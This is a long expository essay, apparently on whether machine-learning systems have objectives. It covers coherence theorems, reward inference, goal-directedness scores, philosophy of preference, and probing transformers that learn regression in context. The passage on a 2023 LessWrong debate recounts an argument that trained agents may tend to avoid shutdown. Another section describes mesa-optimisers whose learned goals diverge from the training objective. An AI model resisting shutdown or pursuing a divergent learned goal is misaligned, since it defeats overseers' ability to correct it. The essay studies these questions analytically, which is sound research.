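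McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to rank the permitted descriptions or to say which is more natural, though they suspect that limits on memory and computation will supply one. It also ignores the form in which an agent holds a belief. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. One can therefore attribute a goal to a system in their sense without taking a position on whether it reasons about that goal, the question Yudkowsky raised with his phrase "explicit internal representation".

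### Why simplicity doesn't settle which reward is right

Machine learning researchers meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer from people's behaviour the reward those people are pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so a reward of zero everywhere fits any data. They looked instead for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out constant rewards, but it assumes that the person being observed is acting optimally.

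Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

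Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it doesn't. Each of these pairs predicts her behaviour perfectly:

- The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each kind of weather and 0 for anything else, and she picks the action with the highest reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she picks the action with the lowest reward.
- The reward is always 0, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.

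The planner in the last pair would also match her behaviour if it were paired with any other reward function, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function unless we make assumptions about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would lead the observer away from a sensible one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that yields π can be used to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three artificial pairs come close to that minimum, because each needs only π and a few extra instructions. A sensible explanation might be that the commuter dislikes getting wet but is a little forgetful and overestimates the chance of rain. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this explanation to need a longer program, because it contains information about her wants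 and biases that the policy alone does not.

Even if the artificial pairs could be excluded, another explanation would remain alongside the sensible one. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more instructions, and the same behaviour then fits a commuter who wants to get wet but systematically fails to.

Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore present their main claims as semi-formal and restrict them to "reasonable" languages. They conclude that observers need assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation can't supply. A machine that acts on its guess about those rewards may do badly. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest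 possible shortfall.

This also affects the test that varied the dataset to find which loss a fitting procedure minimises. A statistician who wanted the *largest* squared error, but always chose the line that was worst by that standard, would return the least-squares line for every dataset. We dismiss this explanation because we assume that statisticians are competent or because we can ask them what they are doing, not because of the lines they choose.

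### Limiting what the utility can depend on

The artificial utility functions all refer to the system's own actions. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who defended coherence arguments in *Why Not Subagents?*, rule this out in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) by making utility depend only on the state at some final time. Their setting has no uncertainty. A policy sees the current state and chooses an action, which determines the next state.

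Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a hall and a study in one step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. Staying in a room is optimal only if neither of the other rooms has higher utility. Since the robot stays wherever it starts, this must be true of every room, so all three must have the same utility, which makes every policy optimal. By contrast, a robot that always went to the kitchen would fit a utility function that ranks the kitchen highest.

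The theorem generalises the example. If a policy sometimes takes A over B and sometimes B over A, the final states it reaches from A and from B must have equal utility. A policy fits only a constant utility function exactly when such equalities link all the final states. For policies that are almost optimal, the utilities must be almost equal. But Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof fails for systems that can't see the full state.

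The theorem also fails if the policy can earn rewards along the way, because the robot is then optimal for a reward for staying put. Wentworth and Lorell infer that critics like Shah's followers have misunderstood coherence. They think coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over some specific stuff, and that it is a substantive property when the system is steering something far from its own actions. This seems right, but we still have to say what that stuff is. If we define the final state to include a log of everything the robot did, each history ends in a different state, and every policy is again optimal for some non-constant utility function.

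A stone is a near-perfect example of a policy of staying put. If we assume it could have rolled anywhere, the theorem implies that it has no preference about where it ends up. If we assume it could not have moved, every utility function fits its behaviour because it had only one option.

Limiting utility to states of the world gives nothing for the finished line, because its predictions don't cause anything. We get further by asking which *loss* the line minimises and allowing only losses that raise the size of each error to some power k. On our three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5), minimising such a loss with k above 1 makes the two outer errors equal and the middle error larger by a factor of

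2^(1/(k − 1)).

The errors of the least-squares line are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so the factor is 2 and k must be 2. Some lines fit no power. For example, the errors of y = 2.5x − 1 are 1, −0.5 and 1, and no power makes the middle error the smallest. Under this restriction, the statement that a line minimises some permitted loss can be false, and for our line it is true only of squared error. But we supplied the data, the set of lines and the family of losses, and we left u out of that family.

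### Comparing a goal with a mechanical description

Another way to handle artificial utility functions is to allow them but penalise them for needing long descriptions. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) compared describing a system as a device, by giving its outputs for each input directly, with describing it as an agent, by giving the function it optimises. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from behaviour alone, and illustrated the method with an object moving around a small grid.

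If both descriptions predict everything the system does, the evidence supports them equally, and their relative probability depends only on their priors. If each extra binary digit in a description halves its prior probability, a device description that is 20 digits shorter than the other description is about a million times more probable.

This approach deals with u, because writing u down means stating the line's whole rule and then adding an instruction to maximise, which makes the agent description longer than the device description. McGregor and colleagues nevertheless think their theorem challenges the approach, because it shows that no deterministic behaviour is exclusive to agents. Orseau and colleagues can answer that their comparison doesn't need such behaviour. It works if a goal is a shorter summary than a rule for some systems, as it may be for an animal that finds its way to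 food from any starting point. It is less clear that the comparison would identify the right goal, given the reversed explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

The finished line counts as a device because two numbers and the form of a straight line describe it completely, while the description in terms of squared error needs three data points, the loss, the restriction to lines and an instruction to minimise. For the fitting procedure, the two descriptions are closer in length. "Minimise squared error" is short and covers every dataset, but the algebra is also short and just as general. When the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the slope is half the difference between the outer heights, and the intercept is the average height minus the slope.

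### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

To make predictions from a utility function, they need a model of agents that make mistakes. They use one in which better actions are more likely, and which otherwise spreads the probability as evenly as possible. For a single decision, the model gives action d in situation s the probability

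π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s)),

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures competence. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as β rises, the best action becomes nearly certain. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of actions and E is the average over what the system really does. For a series of decisions, the terms are added together.

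Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β gives the right direction a probability of 0.8, and the average log probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. It would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, if it always moved towards the cheese, and 0 if it tossed a coin. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate.

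We can score the choice of a fitted line in the same way. The menu is the three lines from the earlier comparison, and the utility of each line is the negative of its total squared error.

| Line chosen | Total squared error | MEG towards low squared error |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2.5x − 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| y = 2.5x − 0.3 | 1.62 | 0.16 |
| y = 2.5x | 2.25 | 1.10 |

The best line gets the maximum score for a choice among three. The nearly best line gets far less, because a competent minimiser would be expected to choose the best one. The worst line also gets the maximum, since the formula allows negative values of β, which describe a system that reliably does badly. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance, which would give the worst line −1.10. The score would still depend on which lines are available, and a longer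 list would raise the maximum.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal square while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal region and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent. The agent headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a function that valued only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. The utility function that best predicts a policy may therefore differ from the one the policy was chosen to maximise.

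The measure is trivial unless its user leaves the system's own actions out of the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues say that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is wide enough. They conclude that calculating a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They also prove that the score is zero for anything the system can't affect. The finished line therefore gets the maximum score for producing its own predictions and zero for every state of the world that those predictions don't change.

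### Observing the system in many environments

If a mouse has only ever found cheese on its left, an observer can't tell whether it is seeking cheese or turning left. Moving the cheese would show which. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, if an agent is known to be optimal, someone who saw its policy in environments with every possible set of dynamics could recover its reward, apart from the scale and zero point. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that changing a system's circumstances might distinguish its true goals from ones that happen to predict its behaviour in a single setting.

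The condition that the agent is known to be optimal matters because a commuter who wants to get wet and always chooses badly will act just like one who wants to stay dry and chooses well, in every climate. Even complete knowledge of a system's responses doesn't identify its goal if the observer may also invent its beliefs. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the theorist knows what the system would do after any sequence of inputs, and can still attribute a goal to any system.

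For the fitted line, testing in more environments makes it harder to identify squared error as the objective. If we add a fourth data point at (3, 12), where the line predicts 7, its total squared error rises from 1.5 to 26.5. The least-squares line for all four points is y = 4x − 1.5, with a total squared error of 9, so our line is no longer optimal for squared error even among lines. It still minimises squared error on the original three points, but if that was always its objective, the new point can't count as a test. The line also still gets the highest possible value of u at every x, including x = 3. An observer who looked for the utility function that best fit the line's behaviour in new environments would therefore choose u over squared error.

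## Whether a utility function must exist inside the agent

If every behaviour is optimal for some utility function, step 4 of the argument needs a further condition to separate the utility functions a system really has from those an observer made up. An obvious candidate is that a real utility function must correspond to something inside the system. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether to require this even of people. The theorems can't settle this, because they start from preferences and leave open what a preference is. The philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg list several conceptions of preference in *Rejecting Representationalism*. Savage thought of preferences as dispositions to choose, and Jeffrey as dispositions to welcome news. Patrick Maher treats them as a device for interpreting behaviour, and James Joyce as a basic attitude of mind.

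The statement that a system has a certain utility function can accordingly mean at least three things:

- *Behavioural*: the function summarises the system's choices.
- *Mental*: the function describes a state of mind that causes the choices.
- *Interpretive*: the function belongs to the best overall interpretation of the system, given what it does and the circumstances in which it does it.

### A summary of choices

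Samuelson proposed his test of consistent choice because he wanted a theory of consumers that didn't rely on utility as a psychological quantity. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a modern version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that an economist who models someone as maximising utility is describing only that person's choices, so a brain scan can't refute the model.

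The best argument for the behavioural reading is that it lets one theory cover very different choosers. A shopper, a committee and purchasing software may respond to prices in the same way for unrelated reasons. An economist can then use the same utility function to predict how a new tax will change what all three buy.

On this reading, the least-squares line has negative squared error as its utility function just because the line minimizes squared error. But by the same standard, it also has the artificial function u, which was built to fit it.

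The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a different objection, that choices reveal preferences only once we know what the chooser believes. Romeo drinks poison beside Juliet when he could have waited for her to wake up and left Verona with her. If we read his preferences directly from his choice, we would conclude that he would rather die than live with Juliet, but he thought she was already dead. A defender of the behavioural reading can redescribe his options as death and life without Juliet, but that description already includes his belief.

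Savage's theorem derives beliefs and utilities together from preferences, but this does not fully answer Hausman. The theorem assumes that the person's probabilities and utilities combine in a particular way, and that she values a given consequence the same in every state. It also requires a description of the acts she is choosing between, so an observer who describes Romeo's options wrongly will derive the wrong utilities.

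### A state that causes choices

Hausman takes a preference to be a comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks options by everything she thinks relevant. On his account, her preferences and beliefs jointly cause her choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a similar view, which they call mentalism. They hold that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which scientists also can't observe directly. They argue that mentalism fits scientific practice better than behaviourism, which treats preferences as constructs that redescribe behaviour. Behaviourism has gone out of fashion in psychology, but Dietrich and List say it remains influential in economics.

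Mentalism's main attraction is that it allows preferences to explain choices. If preferring tea is nothing more than choosing it, we can't explain why a customer chose tea by saying that she prefers it. Knowing the underlying cause of someone's choices also helps us predict what they will do when circumstances change. If we know that Romeo wants to be with Juliet, we can predict that he will put down the poison if he learns she is alive, even though he has never faced that situation.

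A mentalist doesn't have to say where in the brain a preference is. In *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics*, Dietrich and List reject the radical view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes. By the same reasoning, a neural network's goal could be spread over many parameters, so failing to find a stored number for it would not show that the goal was missing. Some state of the network would still have to affect its outputs, and researchers can test for this by intervening on the network.

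On the mental reading, the least-squares line does not have squared error as a utility function. Its slope and intercept produce its predictions, but neither evaluates anything. The statistician's preference for small squared errors helped determine the line, but that preference was hers, and the line would give the same predictions if she changed her mind the next day.

The main difficulty for the mental reading is that people may have no consistent ranking to discover. Economists sometimes measure how bad an illness is by asking people what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be just as good as living with the illness. If someone answers 90%, the illness has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Economists can then reverse the question and ask which state of health is just as good as that gamble. People usually name a state better than the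 original illness, which implies that the illness has a utility below 0.9.

Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, doubts that either of two inconsistent answers is the true one. Suppose someone unexpectedly wins a competition and can take €100 or a coin toss between €0 and €250. She might think of both as gains, or think of the €100 as already hers and the toss as a risk of losing it. If her choice depends on which way she thinks of it, Sugden says it would be a mistake to ask which choice expresses her true preference. Expected utility theory sets conditions for preferences to be consistent with one another, but it has no concept of a true preference behind inconsistent choices. On the interpretation Sugden favours, economists who "correct" such answers are constructing a measure that is useful for public decisions.

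This objection seems stronger against utility functions than against mental states in general. The winner may have real desires that cause whichever choice she makes, even if no single set of numbers describes them all.

### The best interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has a belief or desire if attributing it is part of a reliable way to predict what the system will do. In an essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalled hearing the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. Dennett considered this a perfectly good description, since an opponent who accepts it can count on chasing the queen around the board. Although the program explicitly represented many things, none of them was an instruction or a wish to bring the queen out early. The tendency emerged from rules about other matters.

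This is a strong example against the view that a system can have an aim only if the aim is written down inside it. Unlike the artificial utility functions, the remark about the queen is short and helps an opponent in games the program has not yet played.

David Lewis developed an interpretive account with more constraints. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and wants. The beliefs and desires attributed to Karl should make his behaviour rational and be reasonable for someone with his history. The second constraint would rule out interpreting the commuter as someone who wants to get wet and always fails. Unlike Dennett, Lewis thought of beliefs and desires as inner states that typically cause behaviour, so his account overlaps with the mental reading.

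Ned Block raised the standard objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a table that covers every possible conversation up to that point. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, so an interpreter who relied on its behaviour would attribute beliefs and desires to it. Block thought it plainly had no intelligence, and concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Dennett replied that such a table would be far too large to build, so in practice good conversation is evidence that a system contains something more interesting than a table.

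Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on inner representations. He replied to the chess example by arguing that a program can follow a rule without storing it, but must explicitly represent the positions and moves it is considering. If he is right, Dennett's program shows that a system can have a particular aim without representing it, but not that a system could have aims while representing nothing.

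On the interpretive reading, the fitted line does not have squared error as its objective, because its slope and intercept already give every prediction. The case is stronger for the fitting procedure, since knowing its objective also lets us predict how it will respond to new data. The case might be stronger for a large network too. Its parameters are of little use to a person trying to predict its behaviour, so a description in terms of goals could easily be the best one available, but the goal that best predicts its behaviour need not be low training loss.

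### Zynda's argument

Lyle Zynda showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the preferences in the theorems also fit people whose beliefs break the laws of probability. Suppose someone's preferences fit a probability of 0.7 for dry weather and 0.3 for wet, with these utilities:

| Act | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
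| Take an umbrella | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 1 | 7.3 |

She leaves the umbrella at home. Zynda's argument then goes as follows.

1. Her preferences satisfy the axioms, so some probability function p and utility function u represent her as maximising expected utility.
2. Replace p with b = 9p + 1. The new function assigns 7.3 to dry weather and 3.7 to wet. It assigns 10 to anything certain and 1 to anything impossible. It isn't a probability function, even on a different scale, because 7.3 and 3.7 add up to 11, while the certainty that the weather will be one or the other gets 10.
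3. Replace the decision rule as well. The new rule multiplies each utility by b, subtracts the utility, and then adds the results.
4. The umbrella now scores 6.3 × 6 + 2.7 × 9 = 62.1, and leaving it at home scores 6.3 × 10 + 2.7 × 1 = 65.7. Both numbers are nine times the expected utility. This is true of every act, so the new rule always ranks acts in the same order as the old one.
5. Her preferences therefore fit two descriptions, one with probabilistic beliefs and one without. The theorem uses only her preferences, so it can't show which description is true of her.

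The change of rule is essential. If she used b with the ordinary rule, taking the umbrella would score 77.1 and leaving it at home would score 76.7, so she would take it.

Zynda considered treating as real only what all such descriptions have in common. That includes which events the agent considers more likely, but not how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, think this discards too much. People don't hesitate over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the gap between the two beliefs seems to explain the difference, and an ordering doesn't include it.

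### Representation and reality

Meacham and Weisberg argue against the idea that representation theorems can serve as the foundation of decision theory. They point out that one could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but this would not make it a human teller.

In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers, and takes, the action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

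An interpreter in Dennett's tradition could deny that Holmes can want to harm Adler if he would protect her in every situation. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this objection and answer that anyone who rules the case out is assuming a link between preferences and states of mind, which the theorem doesn't supply. They argue that this assumption is unjustified if it is empirical and uninteresting otherwise.

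Expected utility theory conflicts with the evidence if it is taken as an empirical claim about actual people. Many shoppers will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have also found that people reliably violate the independence and transitivity axioms. One could claim instead that the theory is approximately true of people, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories at the same level of abstraction fit the evidence better. Or one could claim only that the numbers a representation theorem assigns *would* describe people's minds if their preferences satisfied the axioms. But nobody has evidence about such people, and a person could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways. Meacham and Weisberg compare this claim to saying that if humans were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires.

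The alternative is to make the link true by definition, so that "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns. Then no evidence can refute the link, but we need some reason to think that utility in this sense is related to what people want. This definition also makes advice to maximise expected utility pointless, because anyone who has utilities in this sense already does so.

Step 4 is true by definition in the same way, so no one can object to it. But the definition gives no reason to expect the line, or a network, to have anything else we associate with an objective. Meacham and Weisberg also consider the cautious conclusion that people ought to behave *as if* they maximised expected utility. They reply that this amounts to saying people's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, which was already a premise of the argument.

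### Theorems as instruments of measurement

Some philosophers use the theorems for a more modest purpose, which is to measure how strong beliefs and desires are. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, a paper on Frank Ramsey's 1920s theorem, Richard Bradley complains that decision theorists have seldom distinguished this purpose from justifying claims about rational belief and desire. Someone who only wants to measure beliefs and desires can assume that people have them, just as someone reading a thermometer assumes that temperature exists.

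Edward Elliott answers Zynda in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* with an analogy to measuring length. We normally use a scale on which the lengths of two rods add up when we join them end to end. But we could record 10 to the power of the length instead. Rods of two and three metres would then measure 100 and 1,000, and joined end to end they would measure 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. We would have to rewrite every physical law that mentions length, but the rods would be the same. Elliott thinks that b and its unusual decision rule are also only a change of notation, so Zynda's two descriptions attribute the same beliefs.

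Elliott holds that two descriptions fitting the same preferences attribute the same psychology only if we can translate beliefs and utilities separately, using one fixed conversion for each. Zynda's example passes this test, because 9p + 1 converts every probability and the utilities stay the same. The earlier example, in which an observer halved someone's probability of rain and adjusted the utilities to compensate, fails. A consequence that had a utility of 6 now has 12 in rain and 4 in dry weather, so no single conversion links the old utilities to the new ones. Elliott concludes that these two descriptions attribute different psychologies to the same person.

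Attitudes to risk are another such case. One person might think rain 25% likely and be neutral about risk. Another might think it 50% likely but square that probability, to get 25%, when she weighs a bet. They would make the same choices, but on the usual understanding of such models, only the second person has a distinctive attitude to risk.

This reply deals with Zynda's own example but not with his general point, which is that when two psychologies really differ, we can't tell from preferences alone which one a person has. Elliott agrees that behaviour isn't enough. He holds that beliefs and desires exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. Others think that preferences come first, and that probabilities and utilities are just ways of describing them. They would say that all these descriptions mean the same thing, so they don't have to choose between psychologies, but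 they also don't explain what produces the preferences.

Measurement also requires something to measure. The clerk's table of averages has no desires, yet it passed the test for a Bregman loss.

### Does prediction need something inside?

The same disagreement arose over trained agents in a 2023 discussion on LessWrong. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning may tend to avoid being shut down. She assumed that such an agent learns a goal that fits the rewards it received in training, and described that goal as internally represented.

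Alex Turner, who had argued that reward is not the optimization target, saw no reason to think that a network would store a function assigning a number to each observation and then maximise the total. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, answered that utility theory never required this and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't imply it. A policy can be optimal for a reward function without containing a component that represents reward. Some agents do have a component, called a critic, that estimates future reward, and Turner noted that an agent's behaviour can be inconsistent with its critic's estimates. Filan thought this was no more of a problem than writing the wrong momentum on a moving object. Momentum is still conserved despite the label, and the agent may likewise be acting consistently with some other value function.

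Turner accepted that one can nearly always find a reward function that rationalises behaviour after the fact, but objected that this doesn't help predict behaviour in advance. He cited a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes in which the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. Countless reward functions agree with the training reward in those mazes and differ elsewhere, including one that rewards only the bottom-left square in any new maze. Most of them don't imply that the mouse will look for cheese, or head for the top right, when the cheese is somewhere else. Turner said he had predicted both tendencies by thinking about which of the network's computations the rewards had strengthened.

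Krakovna agreed with Filan that her argument didn't need a stored reward function, and offered to say "implicit" representation instead. She also agreed with Turner that fitting the training rewards doesn't by itself predict how a network will generalise, but maintained that it could still predict a tendency to seek power. One objection to Turner's alternative was that he hadn't defined the "motivations" he attributed to the network, so they might turn out to be compatible with a utility function. Turner himself had allowed that a simple utility function might fit the mouse, such as one that assigned value to being near the top right and a bonus to reaching the cheese.

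Filan seems right about the theory, and Turner seems right that it is difficult to use. But prediction doesn't require a stored objective. An opponent of Dennett's chess program can learn from other games to expect its queen to come out early, without knowing anything about its code. A forecaster does need some reason to favour one of the many utility functions that fit the behaviour so far. Watching the system in a wide range of situations can provide that reason, and so can examining how it works.

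## Evidence for objectives encoded inside trained networks

Researchers can examine a neural network far more closely than a brain, because they can read every number it computes and overwrite any of them. To show that a network explicitly represents an objective, they would need to decode the objective from the network's internal states, then change those states and see the behaviour change as predicted. They would also need to show that the network uses the same states on new problems.

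### Probes and interventions

The internal states in question are activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Unlike the network's parameters, they vary with the input. Researchers usually search them with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, predicts the quantity as a weighted sum of the activations.

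Suppose a network is given the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5) and must predict y at x = 3. The least-squares line through the origin has a slope of 2.2, and a probe might recover that number from the activations. But if the activations only contain copies of the three points, a flexible enough probe could do the regression itself. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can't multiply one activation by another. Researchers also run control tasks, in which computing the quantity wouldn't help the network. If a probe recovers the quantity equally well there, its success is weak evidence that the network computes it.

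The network might compute a slope without using it to produce its answer. We can test this by overwriting the encoded slope with 3. If the network uses the slope, its prediction at x = 3 should rise from 6.6 to 9. If the prediction stays at 6.6, the network is getting its answer some other way.

A slope is the result of a calculation, not its objective, so this intervention would not reveal a goal. Turner and several collaborators came closer to finding one in 2023, with the maze-solving network he had cited against Krakovna. They found eleven channels, groups of activations laid out like a map of the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went. This is good evidence that the network encodes a target and uses it. But the target is a place in the maze, and a network can steer towards a place without encoding the reward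 engineers gave it for getting there.

### What counts as a learned optimiser

Yudkowsky's worry about inner optimisation requires a network to search for ways to meet a target as well as store one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta"). The mesa-objective is the objective the network uses in its search, and the base objective is the one training used to select the network.

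On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, their term for a behavioural utility function. They point out that after training, a network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. If the network is a mesa-optimiser, its own objective determines what it does, and that objective may match the base objective only on the training data. They do not claim that every trained network has a mesa-objective, and they leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

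### Transformers that do regression

The closest counterpart to the fitted line is a network that learns to do the fitting. The experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items, called tokens, through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes training a transformer to predict the output of a randomly chosen linear function with 20 inputs, given a list of examples of the function followed by a new input. Training uses a different function each time, so memorising one doesn't help. The transformer has to work out the function from the examples without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Least squares is the best possible method for this problem, so it serves as the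 benchmark.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares also counts as an in-context learner, since it takes in a dataset and returns predictions. Such a transformer therefore resembles the fitting procedure, which adjusts its fit to new data, much more than the fitted line. The difference is that nobody programmed the transformer's method.

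*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a trained transformer's predictions with those of several textbook methods, on problems with eight inputs and up to 40 examples. The transformer's predictions closely matched those of least squares, with an average squared difference below 0.01 after adjusting for the number of inputs. One step of gradient descent and averages of the nearest examples matched the transformer much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit perfectly, and the transformer's predictions followed the one with the smallest weights, which is the standard least-squares choice.

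The best-fitting method depended on how many layers the transformer had. Transformers with one layer were closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues then used probes to look for quantities that a regression algorithm would compute. One was the sum of each input multiplied by its output, which for our three points is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 11. Another was the vector of least-squares weights, which for our points is the slope, 11/5 = 2.2. In a problem with four inputs, the probes could recover the sums from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones. In a control task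 where every function had the same weights, leaving the transformer nothing to infer, the probes were significantly worse at recovering the sums. This makes it less likely that the probes computed the sums entirely by themselves, but the experiment did not intervene on the transformer, and its results were preliminary.

### Gradient descent in a single layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) looked at the weights themselves in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They proved that one layer of attention without softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions adding up to 1, can carry out a step of gradient descent on squared error.

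The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. For a line through the origin, y = wx, take the loss

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

If we start at w = 0, one step of size η moves the slope to (η/n) Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

An attention layer computes sums of this form. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, weights the result by that example's output, and adds up. For our three points and a step size of 0.6, the prediction at x = 3 is

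0.2 × (0 × 0 + 1 × 3 + 5 × 6) = 6.6,

the same as the prediction of the least-squares line through the origin. One step reaches the minimum here only because there is a single parameter and 0.6 happens to be the right step size for these inputs.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds weights like those in the proof, which the proof alone does not establish. They trained a single layer on problems with ten inputs and ten examples, then compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size they could find. On 10,000 test problems, the two gave almost the same predictions. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the ones in the proof, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights did just as well.

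They also tested the layer on inputs from a wider range than it had seen in training, and it did as badly as gradient descent. The right step size depends on the range of the inputs, but the layer's weights fix the step size in advance. In our example, if we double the inputs to 0, 2 and 4 and keep the heights the same, the best slope falls to 1.1, but a step of size 0.6 now gives 4.4. Failing in the same way as gradient descent is better evidence that the layer uses that particular algorithm than success on familiar problems would be.

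A single step from zero does not, however, single out squared error. Suppose the objective were to make Σ yᵢ(wxᵢ), the sum of each output multiplied by its prediction, as large as possible. The first step would be identical. The two objectives part company at the second step, because gradient descent on squared error works on what the first step failed to explain. In our example, the remaining errors are 0, −1.2 and 0.6, and the next change in the slope is proportional to

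1 × (−1.2) + 2 × 0.6 = 0,

so the slope stays at 2.2. The other objective would add another 2.2. Von Oswald and colleagues tried something similar by applying their trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. With a smaller step size for both, the layer's error fell exactly as it did under gradient descent on squared error.

Larger networks matched gradient descent less closely. Transformers with two or five layers did better than the same number of gradient steps, and their behaviour fitted a variant in which each step also transforms the inputs to speed up the descent. For five layers, this variant needed ten extra parameters tuned to the trained network, and averaging the two sets of weights no longer preserved accuracy. Putting softmax back also made the match worse. The claim that these networks implement gradient descent is therefore strongest for a single simplified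 layer, and von Oswald and colleagues expected gradient descent to explain only part of in-context learning.

### Two kinds of squared error

Squared error appears both inside these transformers and in their training, but the two losses measure different things. The shared use of squared error therefore does not show that the transformers represent the loss that trained them.

| | Squared error inside the network | Loss that trained the network |
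|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A slope w | The network's parameters θ |
| Data | The examples in one prompt | The correct answers for new inputs in many prompts |
| When it falls | While the network processes a prompt | While engineers train the network |
| Value in our example | 1.8, the total on the three points | 0.36, if the correct answer at x = 3 is 6 |

The training loss scores the network's answer for a new input against the correct answer, which the network never receives. The network reduces the error on the examples it has, and training favours this because functions that fit those examples usually also give good answers for the new input.

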